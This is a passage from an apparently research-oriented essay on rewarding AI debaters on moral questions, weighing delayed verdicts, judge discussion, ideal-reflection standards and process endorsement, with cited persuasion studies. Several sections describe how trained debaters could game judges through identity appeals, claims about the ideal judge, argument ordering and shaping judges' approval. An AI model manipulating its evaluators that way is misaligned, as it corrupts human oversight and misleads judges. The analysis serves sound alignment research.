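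Asking judges for their reasons can sway the verdict, though. In the three experiments of *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who thought about the reasons for their choices gave more weight to moral norms, such as the norm against harming someone. The usual way of scoring moral dilemmas showed no effect, because it mixes sensitivity to norms with sensitivity to consequences and a general preference for doing nothing. In the ventilator case, asking for reasons might help B whether or not B is right, because B's argument rests on a norm against taking the machine away.

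### How long AI persuasion lasts

A week's delay may be too short, because a delay filters out only the persuasion that fades before judges are asked again. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In a separate study, Hackenburg and colleagues could still detect a small part of the AI's effect after five to ten months. The studies used different models, so their results can't be combined to estimate how quickly persuasion fades, but both suggest that much of a debater's influence on judges would remain after seven days.

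There is also little sign that weaker forms of persuasion fade first, which is the assumption behind delayed rewards. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI kept about 14% of its effect, at least as large a share as the human persuaders, who kept about 5%, falling from 7.3 points to 0.4. Hackenburg and colleagues might have expected the AI's effect to fade faster, because people tend to hold opinions less firmly when they adopted them without much scrutiny, and the AI's long, rapid messages may have left less room for scrutiny than the humans' short, slow ones. This evidence is indirect, since nobody sorted the arguments into sound and unsound ones, but it is still the closest check on the assumption.

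Changes in moral judgments may last longer than changes in political ones. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change the rating, and four with a neutral one. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later.

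The abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. The chatbot also argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, and if ratings are noisy, they would tend to move in those directions anyway. The neutral conversations wouldn't show this clearly, because they mixed high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this explanation out. Only 47 people took part in the follow-up, and only 26 were in the comparison that included strictness, so the finding needs to be repeated with a larger sample. If it holds, a two-week delay would remove almost none of a debater's influence on a moral question.

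A debater facing a judge who already disagrees could also earn a lasting reward just by making the judge less confident. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but conversations meant to strengthen those views had no such effect.

Waiting also exposes judges to influence from outside the debate. Many will talk to chatbots during the week, perhaps to the same model that argued both sides. The best evidence suggests this is a minor worry. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly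 persuasive conversation.

### Discussion among judges

Judges who talk to one another can catch each other's mistakes and fill gaps in each other's memory. Deliberative polling applies the same idea to the public. Organisers survey a sample of citizens, give them balanced information, have them discuss it in moderated groups, and then survey them again. These polls show how opinions change, but on a moral question they also lack a known correct answer to check those opinions against.

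Carro and colleagues tested discussion after AI debates on factual questions, where they could check the result. Small groups of judges read a debate, answered separately, and then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. The study's largest gains came from voting without discussion. A few minutes of talk between strangers is a weak form of deliberation, and a longer process might do better.

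Deliberation can make panels of AI judges less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, those rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Minority judges with the right background belief changed their answers more often than those with the wrong one. Panels of seven judges that mixed different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% accuracy during discussion, while panels of seven identical judges got slightly worse.

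The rules of the discussion can also change a moral verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had AI models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. The models exchanged views for up to four rounds, much as a panel of judges would. They either answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, or took turns, so that later speakers heard the earlier verdicts before answering.

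GPT-4.1 appeared to yield more to Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the models took turns than when they answered at the same time. When they answered at the same time, they agreed in the first round on 66.1% of the disputes, and GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 3.1%. When they took turns, they agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of disputes if GPT-4.1 spoke second, but on only about 40% if Claude did. In discussions between three models, GPT-4.1 steered over 70% of disputes towards clearing the person who had posted when it spoke first and Claude spoke last, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

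These were older models discussing cases with each other, so the figures don't apply to people. But they matter for debates because a debater needs to persuade only the judges who will sway the rest. If the first judge to speak usually sways the others, debaters will learn to write for that judge. A developer can prevent much of this by collecting private verdicts before any discussion, changing the speaking order between debates, and averaging private verdicts afterwards instead of asking for a consensus.

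### Training a model to predict slow judgments

All of these procedures are slow and expensive. Training can require many thousands of debates, and a developer who waits a week for each verdict will get very little feedback. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) proposes collecting many quick judgments and a few slow, careful ones, then training a model to predict the slow judgments from the quick ones. In the ventilator case, the model would see the transcript and the immediate credence of 0.70, and try to predict the slow judgment of 0.55. The developer could then use the prediction to reward debaters on the same day.

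Evans and colleagues tested the idea on factual questions. People judged whether one quantity was larger than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, or whether a politician's statement was true. They gave a probability after 15 or 30 seconds and could revise it twice, with several more minutes to think. The researchers collected more than 25,000 judgments and measured each method's error as the average squared difference between the slow judgment it predicted and the real one.

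On the estimation questions, a method that always guessed 50% scored 0.138. The best method scored 0.098 when it could learn from all the slow judgments set aside for training. When the researchers hid about 97% of those judgments, the best score was 0.112, which is still roughly two thirds of the improvement over guessing 50%.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of this method. The slow judgments were too similar to the quick ones, which makes predicting them easier but less useful, and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. The two best methods also didn't use the text of the questions, so they couldn't have handled a question that nobody had answered yet. Current language models can read a debate, which would remove much of that last obstacle, but a developer would still need real delayed verdicts to train them on. The method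 doesn't require a correct answer, because it predicts what a person will later think.

The research organisation Ought worked on the study with Oxford researchers. On its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, Ought describes the work as a step towards training fast AI systems to imitate increasingly careful human judgment. It says such a system should also recognise unfamiliar cases and respond cautiously, for example by asking a person. The page lists the web app for collecting judgments as discontinued.

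*RLHS* (2025) replaces the wait with a simulation. An evaluator talks to an advice chatbot, makes a decision, sees a simulated outcome, and only then rates the advice. This should reduce the chatbot's incentive to make people too optimistic. The method suits choices that people can recognise as good or bad once they see what happened. A simulation could show the ventilator judge that the second patient survived, but both debaters may already have agreed that this was likely. B would still say that the hospital had no right to take the machine.

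If debaters are rewarded on a model's prediction of the judge's later verdict, training will find arguments that the model wrongly predicts will still persuade the judge a week later. The problem is worse if the model relies heavily on quick judgments, because whatever raises the immediate judgment of 0.70 will also raise the prediction. A developer would need to keep collecting judges' actual verdicts a week after the newest debates, and retrain the model when its predictions drift from those verdicts.

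### Arguments built to last

Even with real delayed verdicts, a debater can favour material that the judge is likely to remember, such as vivid images. After a week, the judge may remember B's description of a family at the bedside and forget the survival figures that supported A's case. The fall from 0.70 to 0.55 would then measure forgetting, and the developer would be penalising A for using an argument that was hard to remember. Letting the judge reread the transcript before answering again would remind them of the figures, but would also restore the effect of any tricks that had worn off.

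A debater can also tie the verdict to the judge's self-image. If A tells the judge that a person of their integrity follows the evidence even when it is painful, moving back towards no will feel like a failure of integrity. AI systems seem able to use such methods. In an experiment on charitable giving by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated the AI above professional fundraisers for appealing to their identity and for leading them from small commitments to larger ones. But these ratings were impressions, and people also rated the AI higher on every other technique. About four and a half months later, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision to donate, so appeals of this kind may not last.

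Public commitment is probably the more serious problem. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite research in which leaders who changed a moral stance looked hypocritical and less worthy of support. A judge who has defended "yes" in front of colleagues has a reputational reason to keep defending it, whatever the merits of the ventilator case. A debater could add to this pressure by urging the judge to take a stand. A developer could create it accidentally by having judges discuss the case openly, and might then treat their unchanged verdicts a week later as a sign that the arguments were good.

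Private ballots and a rule against addressing the judge personally would each remove some of this pressure. The developer can also repeat the jargon test, replacing the jargon with an appeal to the judge's identity, and compare the credences a week later. If the credences still lean towards whichever side made the appeal, a week's delay hasn't removed the appeal's effect.

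## Rewarding what the judge would think after ideal reflection

Delays and discussion may bring a judge a little closer to a considered view. A developer could try to aim for that view directly by rewarding the side the judge would favour after ideal reflection, with the knowledge and unlimited time that Irving and Askell imagined.

An ideal judge would know that an invented statistic was false, wouldn't forget the survival figures within a week, and wouldn't worry about looking inconsistent in front of colleagues. Most tricks that work on real judges would therefore fail. But to reward debaters by this standard, the developer has to specify who the ideal judge is and then find out what they would think.

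### Three versions of the ideal

In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly. The observer has no personal stake and no feelings for particular people, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The observer's knowledge is limited to non-moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were right.

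Peter Railton's 1986 account replaces the observer with an adviser, a better-informed version of the person being advised. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, quotes Railton's definition of a person's good as what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. The adviser's desires for itself don't count. An adviser who has learned to appreciate fine wine may want an expensive bottle, but needn't recommend one to an actual self who couldn't taste the difference. Railton's definition concerns a person's own good, so using it for a moral verdict goes somewhat beyond its scope.

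Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI system. The system would work out what humanity would wish for if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky also warned that the extrapolation might produce many different results, leave people in conflict with themselves, or reach conclusions that their present selves couldn't understand.

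Firth's observer is the same for everyone, while Railton's adviser depends on the person being advised. This difference affects how a developer should interpret a disagreement between two judges.

| Standard | Instruction to the judge | If two judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | How likely would a fully informed, impartial observer think it is that the hospital may take the ventilator? | At least one has guessed wrong |
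| Railton's adviser | If you knew everything relevant and reasoned without error, what would you want yourself to conclude? | Both may be right, each about their own adviser |
| Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition | If everyone knew more and thought better, what would they agree on, if anything? | At least one has guessed wrong, perhaps by expecting agreement where there would be none |

Under Firth's standard, the developer can average the judges' answers, because they are all estimates of the same thing. Under Railton's standard, ten judges who answer 0.9 and ten who answer 0.1 may all be right, and the average of 0.5 would be right for none of them.

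### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Knowing everything about a choice includes knowing what its outcomes are like for the people who live through them. In the ventilator case, the ideal judge would need to know what it is like to be each of the two patients, the doctor and a relative.

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that no adviser could learn this in a way that makes its verdict authoritative. If the adviser lived each possible life in turn and remembered the earlier ones, those memories would spoil the later experiences. Part of being the second patient is not knowing whether a machine will come, and an adviser who remembers the outcome can't feel that uncertainty.

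In the "amnesia" version, the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next and gets all the memories back at the end. This makes each experience genuine, but the adviser may judge the same life differently at different times, and it isn't obvious which judgment should be final. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. It also arises before any idealizing starts, since a developer would have to decide whether to idealize the judge at 20 or at 50.

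Sobel also worries that the adviser might think the actual person would be better off dead. After gaining so much knowledge and experience, it might see an ordinary human life the way most people would see their own life after severe brain damage.

Don Loeb's objections, published in 1995, are more practical. Learning this much would take many lifetimes, and the adviser's opinions might keep changing as they learned more. Restricting the adviser to the science of the judge's own day would make learning easier, but then a person's good would depend on what scientists happened to know at the time. J. David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that nobody could know everything unless their psychology changed. Many different changes would make this possible, and the resulting people might want different things.

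Most of these arguments are weaker when the ideal judge only has to score a debate. The ventilator judge compares two ways a hospital could use one machine, which is much easier than ranking every life a person might lead. The judge also doesn't have to give advice about whether the judge's own life is worth living. Rough comparisons may be good enough, as they are when people compare a good meal with a good film.

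The developer can also ask for less than full information. Norlin (1995), reviewing related work by the philosopher Connie Rosati, notes that her arguments apply only to advisers who know everything about the options, not to an adviser who knows as much as the person is capable of knowing. In the ventilator case, such an adviser might be the same judge after some months of talking to doctors, patients and families. But Velleman's point still applies to this judge, because those conversations could go in many ways.

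### Why the ideal judge's opinion should count

Rosati (1995) argues that a person's good has to connect with something the person cares about. Norlin explains this with a tactless person whose adviser is their own idealized self. The adviser needs empathy to understand how much the person hurts their friends, but if the person has no empathy, they may not care what this adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate recommends it.

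Her other argument is that appreciating both a life of sympathy and a life of indifference from the inside would require the adviser to change so completely that it would have no stable character left from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks this shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, which doesn't show that it is impossible.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to the argument about authority. People's present motives can include ideals about who they want to become, so a judge who wants to be more compassionate has a reason to listen to a more compassionate version of themselves. The reply doesn't work for judges who have no such wish.

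Shemmer describes a fully informed self who goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and who now wants the actual self to convert too. The actual self has no good reason to follow. If the ventilator judge's ideal self came to believe that a treatment, once begun, is sacred, should debater B get the higher score because of that? Shemmer would require the ideal self to be able to justify its advice, at least to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. Stipulating that the ideal self is benevolent wouldn't help, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to explain what that is.

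A developer needs a reason to train on the ideal judge's verdict, which the actual judge in a debate doesn't have to obey. The main argument for rewarding verdicts was that doing so leaves the moral question to the actual judge, so a developer can't use it to defend a verdict that judge would reject.

### Why idealize at all

David Enoch asked in "Why Idealize?" (2005) what justifies the move from actual to ideal attitudes. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) summarises Enoch's argument, which uses a watch as an example. Charging the battery makes sense because there is a correct time, and a charged watch is more likely to show it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong.

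If there is no moral truth beyond people's attitudes, the judge's 0.70 would determine the right answer rather than estimate it, and the developer would need some reason other than accuracy to prefer a more careful verdict. If there is an independent moral truth, careful reflection may help to find it, but the ideal verdict is only an indicator of that truth.

Enoch considers other justifications for appealing to ideal attitudes. One is that they may fit our considered opinions about what is good better than actual attitudes do. He replies that many theories could be built to fit those opinions. Another is that people often imagine an option more fully before deciding whether it is good, but he thinks they do this because they assume there is something to get right. He accepts that his argument doesn't work against a philosopher who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value.

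Sobel, whose earlier paper had attacked full-information theories, defends idealization here. He argues that the point of informing people is to let them respond to what an option is really like. To find someone's favourite ice cream, a careful tester would have them cleanse their palate between flavours, be equally hungry each time, and taste the flavours in varying orders. The tester needn't know the winner beforehand, or think that there is a winner independent of the taster's preferences. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

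Sobel's reply seems good enough for part of the ventilator question. A judge who wrongly thinks the first patient could manage without the machine is responding to a choice the hospital doesn't face, and correcting that mistake doesn't require a theory of moral truth. The reply doesn't help much when judges picture both patients accurately and still disagree morally.

### Who chooses the ideal

Critics of idealization doubt that there is a good way to decide how the ideal judge reflects. The facts don't determine whether a judge thinks best in a calm mood or while vividly imagining the patients. Calling either state a bias assumes a standard of good reflection, which the ideal was supposed to supply.

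The developer could let the judge choose how to reflect. But the judge may be as torn about that as about the ventilator question. Some judges would also choose badly, for instance by refusing to hear anything that might upset their religious or political views. If their present preferences determine which method is right, they can't be mistaken about it.

The reply that judges would choose differently if they were better informed is circular, because the developer needs a method of idealizing to find out which method the ideal judge would choose. The judge's approval of the method after going through it is not enough either, because somebody who has been successfully brainwashed will probably approve of the brainwashing.

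The next problem is indeterminacy, since the conclusions a judge reaches after ideal reflection may depend on the order of their experiences. Suppose a judge spends a year working in intensive care and another year with families whose relatives died waiting for a machine. Whichever year comes first may shape how the judge understands the other. Reflection may eventually lead to the same conclusions in either order, but nobody knows whether it does.

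A third objection is that the standard makes people passive. Suppose the ideal judge has finished reflecting and asks whether the hospital may take the ventilator. Under the standard, they should look to whatever they would conclude in ideal conditions. But they are already in those conditions, so they have nobody else to consult and must take a position themselves. If even the ideal judge has to do that, it isn't obvious why the actual judge should always defer to the ideal one.

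### Two ideal judges and one ventilator

Suppose the ventilator judge starts with two conflicting convictions, that hospitals should use scarce machines where they will save the most lives and that doctors shouldn't abandon a patient they have begun to treat. The developer imagines two ideal versions of this judge. Both know every medical fact, have met everyone involved, and make no mistakes in logic. Both look for a balance between general principles and their reactions to particular cases.

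The first version cares more about simple principles that apply everywhere. It notices that few people object when a doctor gives the last free machine to the patient with better chances, and it can't find a principle that explains why the order of arrival should matter. Its credence in yes is 0.85. The second version gives more weight to strong reactions that survive scrutiny. Its reluctance to take the machine away doesn't fade however long it thinks, and it treats this as a sign that starting a treatment creates an obligation. Its credence in yes is 0.15.

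Neither has made an error that the other could point out. In science, one might prefer simpler theories because they have tended to predict better, but there is no similar record for moral theories. The judge's own habits don't settle the disagreement either if the judge sometimes reasons from principles and sometimes from cases.

If the developer gives the first version a weight of *w* and the second 1 − *w*, debater A receives

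0.85*w* + 0.15(1 − *w*) = 0.15 + 0.70*w*.

A's score can therefore be anything from 0.15 to 0.85 with the same medical facts, arguments and judge, depending on a weight that nobody knows how to set.

### Evidence, votes and bargains

One reply to these problems is to treat the ideal verdict as evidence about what is right, without claiming that it makes anything right. This removes the circularity, because the developer no longer needs the ideal judge to define its own standard. The actual judge also no longer has to be passive, because they can listen to the ideal judge as they would to a wise friend and still disagree. And if there is a moral truth to find, Enoch's watch example becomes an argument for idealizing. But the two ideal judges still reach different verdicts, and we seem to have no independent way to check which is right.

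Another reply is to let several idealized versions of the judge vote or bargain. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed something similar for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate.

With one delegate each, the two ventilator judges would tie in a vote, so bargaining works better. They could agree that hospitals should tell patients on admission that a ventilator is theirs for a trial period, after which doctors will review who needs it most. The first version gets a rule that moves machines to where they save more lives, and the second gets one under which nobody breaks a promise. This might well be better policy than anything the debaters proposed, but the patient in this case received no such warning, so the judge can't use the bargain to decide which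 debater should win. Someone also has to choose the delegates and the voting rule, which brings back the earlier problem of choosing a method of reflection.

| Objection | Treating the ideal as evidence | Voting and bargaining | If the ideal only scores a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could be fully informed | Helps: better informed is enough | Doesn't help | Much weaker |
| Too many voices | Doesn't help | Helps: each voice gets a vote | Remains |
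| No authority over the actual person | Helps: the person can reject advice | Helps a little, if the person accepts the voting rule | Weaker, but undercuts deference to the judge |
| Why idealize? | Answers it, if there is a moral truth | Doesn't help | Remains for anything beyond correcting facts and logic |
| Circularity | Answers it | Doesn't help | Remains: the developer has to pick a method |
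| Indeterminacy | Doesn't help | Helps where the delegates can agree | Remains, and can decide who wins |
| Passivity | Answers it | Doesn't help | Weaker: a score doesn't bind the judge |

Some indeterminacy is tolerable. No plausible ideal version of the judge would want the hospital to auction the ventilator, or to rely on a survival figure that A made up. A developer could penalise what every plausible version would reject and ignore the ideal where the versions disagree, much as Yudkowsky's proposal relies on agreement. But then neither debater would earn anything for the ventilator verdict itself, and the same would probably be true of most questions contested enough to need a debate.

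### Guessing at the ideal verdict

Even if the developer could settle on one ideal judge, the actual judge would have to guess at the ideal judge's credence. In a discussion of David Hume's ethics, the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord pointed out that people who disagree about the effects of someone's character will disagree in the same way about what an ideal observer would think of that person, so the observer doesn't give them a common standard.

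Kawall's *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) argues that we can make good guesses about an ideal observer's reactions without being omniscient, just as we can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate. Firth was explaining what makes acts right, and didn't tell people to imagine themselves in the observer's place when they deliberate. They can use whatever methods work, including conversations that expose their prejudices and the example of admirable people. Kawall's example is Dorothy Day, who spent her life helping the poor and knew a great deal about them. She didn't base her moral decisions on the motion of distant comets, so it seems unlikely that an ideal observer would.

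This is convincing for torture, Kawall's example of an easy case, but less so for the ventilator, where admirable and well-informed people disagree. Kawall argues that a guess can count as knowledge if the method behind it is reliable, even when the person can't prove that it is. That may be right about knowledge, but a developer has to find out which judges are reliable before training on their scores. The developer could check predictions about bats against what the bats did, but has no such check for predictions about an ideal observer.

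So the developer would be rewarding debaters according to the judge's guess about the ideal verdict. This is still a verdict reward, but the judge answers a different question. The new question might help, because a judge who answers 0.70 for themselves might answer 0.60 for their ideal self after noticing that A's confident tone had impressed them. But they might equally assume that their ideal self agrees with them and give 0.70 for both. A developer could test whether the new wording makes judges less open to tricks by asking half the judges each question and repeating the jargon test. Practical proxies, such as asking the judge again after a week, at least produce a number that depends on more than the judge's imagination.

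### How debaters would use the ideal judge

The easiest way to game this criterion is to claim that the judge would agree with you after ideal reflection. Debater A can tell the judge that anyone who thought about it long enough would agree that the machine should go where it saves a life. B could quote a hospital record if A exaggerated the patient's chances, but B can only answer this claim by asserting the opposite.

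The claim helps a debater most when they use it to explain away the judge's doubts. If the judge hesitates to take the machine from a patient, A can call this a bias that an ideal judge wouldn't have, and cite Firth, whose ideal observer has no feelings for particular people. B can reply that Railton's adviser is vividly informed, so the judge should trust the picture of the family at the bedside. A can answer that a vividly informed judge would picture the other patient's family too. None of these arguments is silly, but the debaters have stopped discussing whether a patient has a claim to a machine already in use.

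Debaters have good reason to argue about what the ideal judge is like. In the example with two ideal judges, A gains 0.14 by persuading the judge to raise the weight on the first version from 0.5 to 0.7. A can do this with a speech about simple principles that doesn't mention either patient and would also work in a debate about taxes. Training would tend to produce debaters who are good at redescribing the ideal judge, whatever the topic.

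A debater can also exploit the order in which the judge learns things. But order makes no difference if the judge follows the rules of probability and the arguments carry separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the ventilator judge starts with a probability of 0.40 for yes, A's argument multiplies the odds of yes by 4, and B's divides them by 4. The judge ends at 0.40 whoever goes first.

Now suppose early arguments affect how the judge weighs later ones. Once the judge's credence rises above 0.70 or falls below 0.30, an argument for the other side changes the odds by a factor of only 2.

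| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's argument, then B's | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| B's argument, then A's | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The same two arguments leave the judge at 0.57 or 0.25, depending on which comes first. On a factual question, at least one of these results would be wrong. On a moral question, the first argument may have changed how the judge sees the case, as an early experience can shape a person's values. Whichever result the judge reaches may then seem to them like the natural outcome of reflection. A debater that speaks first can therefore choose where the judge's reflection starts, and one that speaks second can still choose which of its own points to put first.

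Averaging over both speaking orders, as with plain verdicts, gives 0.41 and removes the benefit of speaking first. But the gap of 0.32 between the two orders would be a sign that the ideal verdict, too, may depend on order. Debaters can also still benefit from arranging their own points well, since even six points can come in 720 orders. Sobel's ice cream test varies the order of the flavours to find a preference that the order might hide. But if the order helps to create the judge's moral view, the average may not be a view that the judge would hold after any course of reflection.

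A rule against mentioning the ideal judge would stop the most obvious appeals, but debaters could still say that a point "only seems compelling at first", or present a preference for simple principles as common sense. To catch this, a developer could ask a second group of judges to score the same debates on the plain question of whether the hospital may take the ventilator, with no mention of an ideal. If training kept raising a debater's score on the ideal question but not on the plain one, the debater would probably be improving only at arguing about the ideal judge.

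## Asking judges whether they endorse how their minds were changed

Judges can only guess what an ideal version of themselves would think, but they can say whether they mind how a debate changed their view. Suppose debater A tells the story of the second patient, a mother of two waiting for a ventilator, and the judge's credence in yes rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The developer then tells the judge that the story caused most of this increase, and asks whether they approve of having changed their mind that way. Approving of how their mind changed is called process endorsement, and it is separate from approving of the new opinion.

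People can approve of a belief or desire but not of how they came to have it. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, gives the example of loving to play the piano but hating the teacher's techniques. A judge could think that "yes" is the right answer and still resent how A persuaded them.

The criterion is meant to measure whether a debater changed the judge's mind in a way the judge accepts by their own standards. It keeps some of the deference to the judge that made verdict rewards attractive, and it lets a developer penalise tricks without knowing the right answer about ventilators.

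### Finding out what changed the judge's mind

To find out what moved judges, the developer can give one large group the full transcript and another the same transcript without the story. If the first group ends at 0.70 on average and the second at 0.48, the story accounts for 0.22 of the 0.30 rise. This is better than asking judges what moved them, since most of Liu and colleagues' judges couldn't tell which side was using the added rhetoric.

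If *e* is the judge's approval of the story's influence, from 0 to 1, the developer can pay A

0.08 + 0.22*e*

and take the same amount from B. With full approval, A earns the whole +0.30 that a reward for movement would give. With none, A earns +0.08 for everything else it said.

The figure of 0.22 is an average, so the story may have had little effect on this judge. Cutting the story may also weaken a later argument that refers back to it. If the explanation is wrong, the judge is approving of something that didn't happen. Each passage the developer wants to test also needs another group of judges.

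### Persuasion and manipulation

Most people would probably accept having their mind changed by a good reason but object to having it changed by a trick. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) makes a distinction like this for AI systems, between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits their biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making.

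They also separate the process from its outcome. Someone might use honest arguments to persuade a parent to cook a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Process endorsement concerns only the honesty and fairness of the persuasion, so a judge could approve of the process and still reach the wrong answer.

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the health benefits of exercise while also shaming the client about their body. A debater can mix the two just as easily in 200 words. The developer also can't count every emotional appeal as manipulation, because good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account.

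Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has trouble with some cases. Nagging is manipulative, but it is open and needn't deceive anyone. If all non-rational influence counted, graphic warnings about smoking would be manipulative, and so would asking people to imagine themselves in someone else's position.

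*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the account that best supports process endorsement. It defines manipulation as hidden influence, which exploits a person's weaknesses in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. People who find out afterwards feel "played". But once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like anything else that bears on their decision. Telling the judge about the story gives them that chance, though only after the story has had its effect.

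Judges know that both debaters are trying to persuade them, but they may not know how. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition of covertness that fits this situation: the degree to which a person is unaware of the specific ways an AI system is trying to change them.

Many accounts of manipulation also require intent, which is hard to establish for an AI system. On the philosopher Michael Klenk's less demanding account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals good reasons. This fairly describes a debater trained only on verdicts, since it earns the same reward whether or not its method reveals good reasons. Keith Dowding, a political theorist, sets a stricter standard for democratic debate, under which persuaders may not appeal to reasons they don't accept themselves. Self-play with assigned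 sides would often break that rule, but the rule seems too strict here, since judges can know that the developer assigned the sides.

Asking judges whether they endorse how their minds were changed doesn't reliably detect manipulation, because people sometimes approve of being manipulated. Someone who has resolved to leave an abusive partner may be glad that a friend manipulated them into not going back. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, goes further and argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous. A judge may also resent an honest argument because it was blunt.

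### Approval before, after and with full information

Christman's theory of autonomy is the closest philosophical model for the test. On this theory, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three conditions hold, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person didn't resist the desire's development when they paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Second, the lack of resistance isn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the person's reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

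Christman later extended the theory from desires to values and other states of mind, which makes it easier to apply to a judge's credence. Under the second condition, approval given immediately shouldn't count if the story has left the judge too upset to think, and the developer should ask again when the judge is calmer.

The first condition covers both what people did accept and what they would have accepted. Christman concedes that the hypothetical part is "notoriously problematic", because irrelevant accidents could affect what someone would have thought. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he also considers the worry that theories of this kind may demand more self-knowledge than most people have. A judge, for example, may not know whether they approve of how their mind was changed.

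A developer therefore has to choose which approval counts. It can ask before the debate whether the judge would mind if a story about one patient changed their view, or ask afterwards, when the judge has read the story and knows how it affected them. Or it can try to estimate what the judge would approve of with full information, which brings back the problem of choosing between ideal judges.

### When the influence also produces the approval

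The main objection to asking judges afterwards is that a successful manipulation can change what they approve of as well as what they believe. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. It models a person's preferences as something an AI system can change, and compares different ways of scoring the system.

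In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later exposure at +100. If the system's reward is the sum of Bob's ratings at each step, its total is 0 after two exposures and +100 after three. If its reward is instead the rating Bob gives at the end for everything it did, one exposure is enough to make the reward positive, because by then he is a believer.

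Process endorsement after a debate resembles that final rating. Suppose A tells its story and then remarks that only a serious moral thinker would let this woman's situation affect them. If the remark raises the judge's approval from 0.5 to 0.9, A earns an extra 0.09. The remark may not change the judge's credence, so a developer could miss it unless they test what changed the approval as well as what changed the credence.

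The pattern of approval can't show whether the influence was bad, either. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For example, a judge might think that hospitals should put members of one religion first, then lose this prejudice during a debate. Like Bob, this judge would have objected beforehand but would approve afterwards.

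| Whose approval counts | What happens to Bob | What happens in the ventilator debate |
|---|---|---|
| The person before | The system leaves him alone, but if he already believes the theories, it keeps him that way | A judge who distrusts stories can rule out one that would have taught them something |
| The person after | The system makes him a believer | The story can help to produce its own approval |
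| Both | The system does nothing | A earns little for a change that the judge would have resisted, even a good one |
| A fully informed person | The designer has to decide which Bob is right | The developer has to decide which ideal judge is right |

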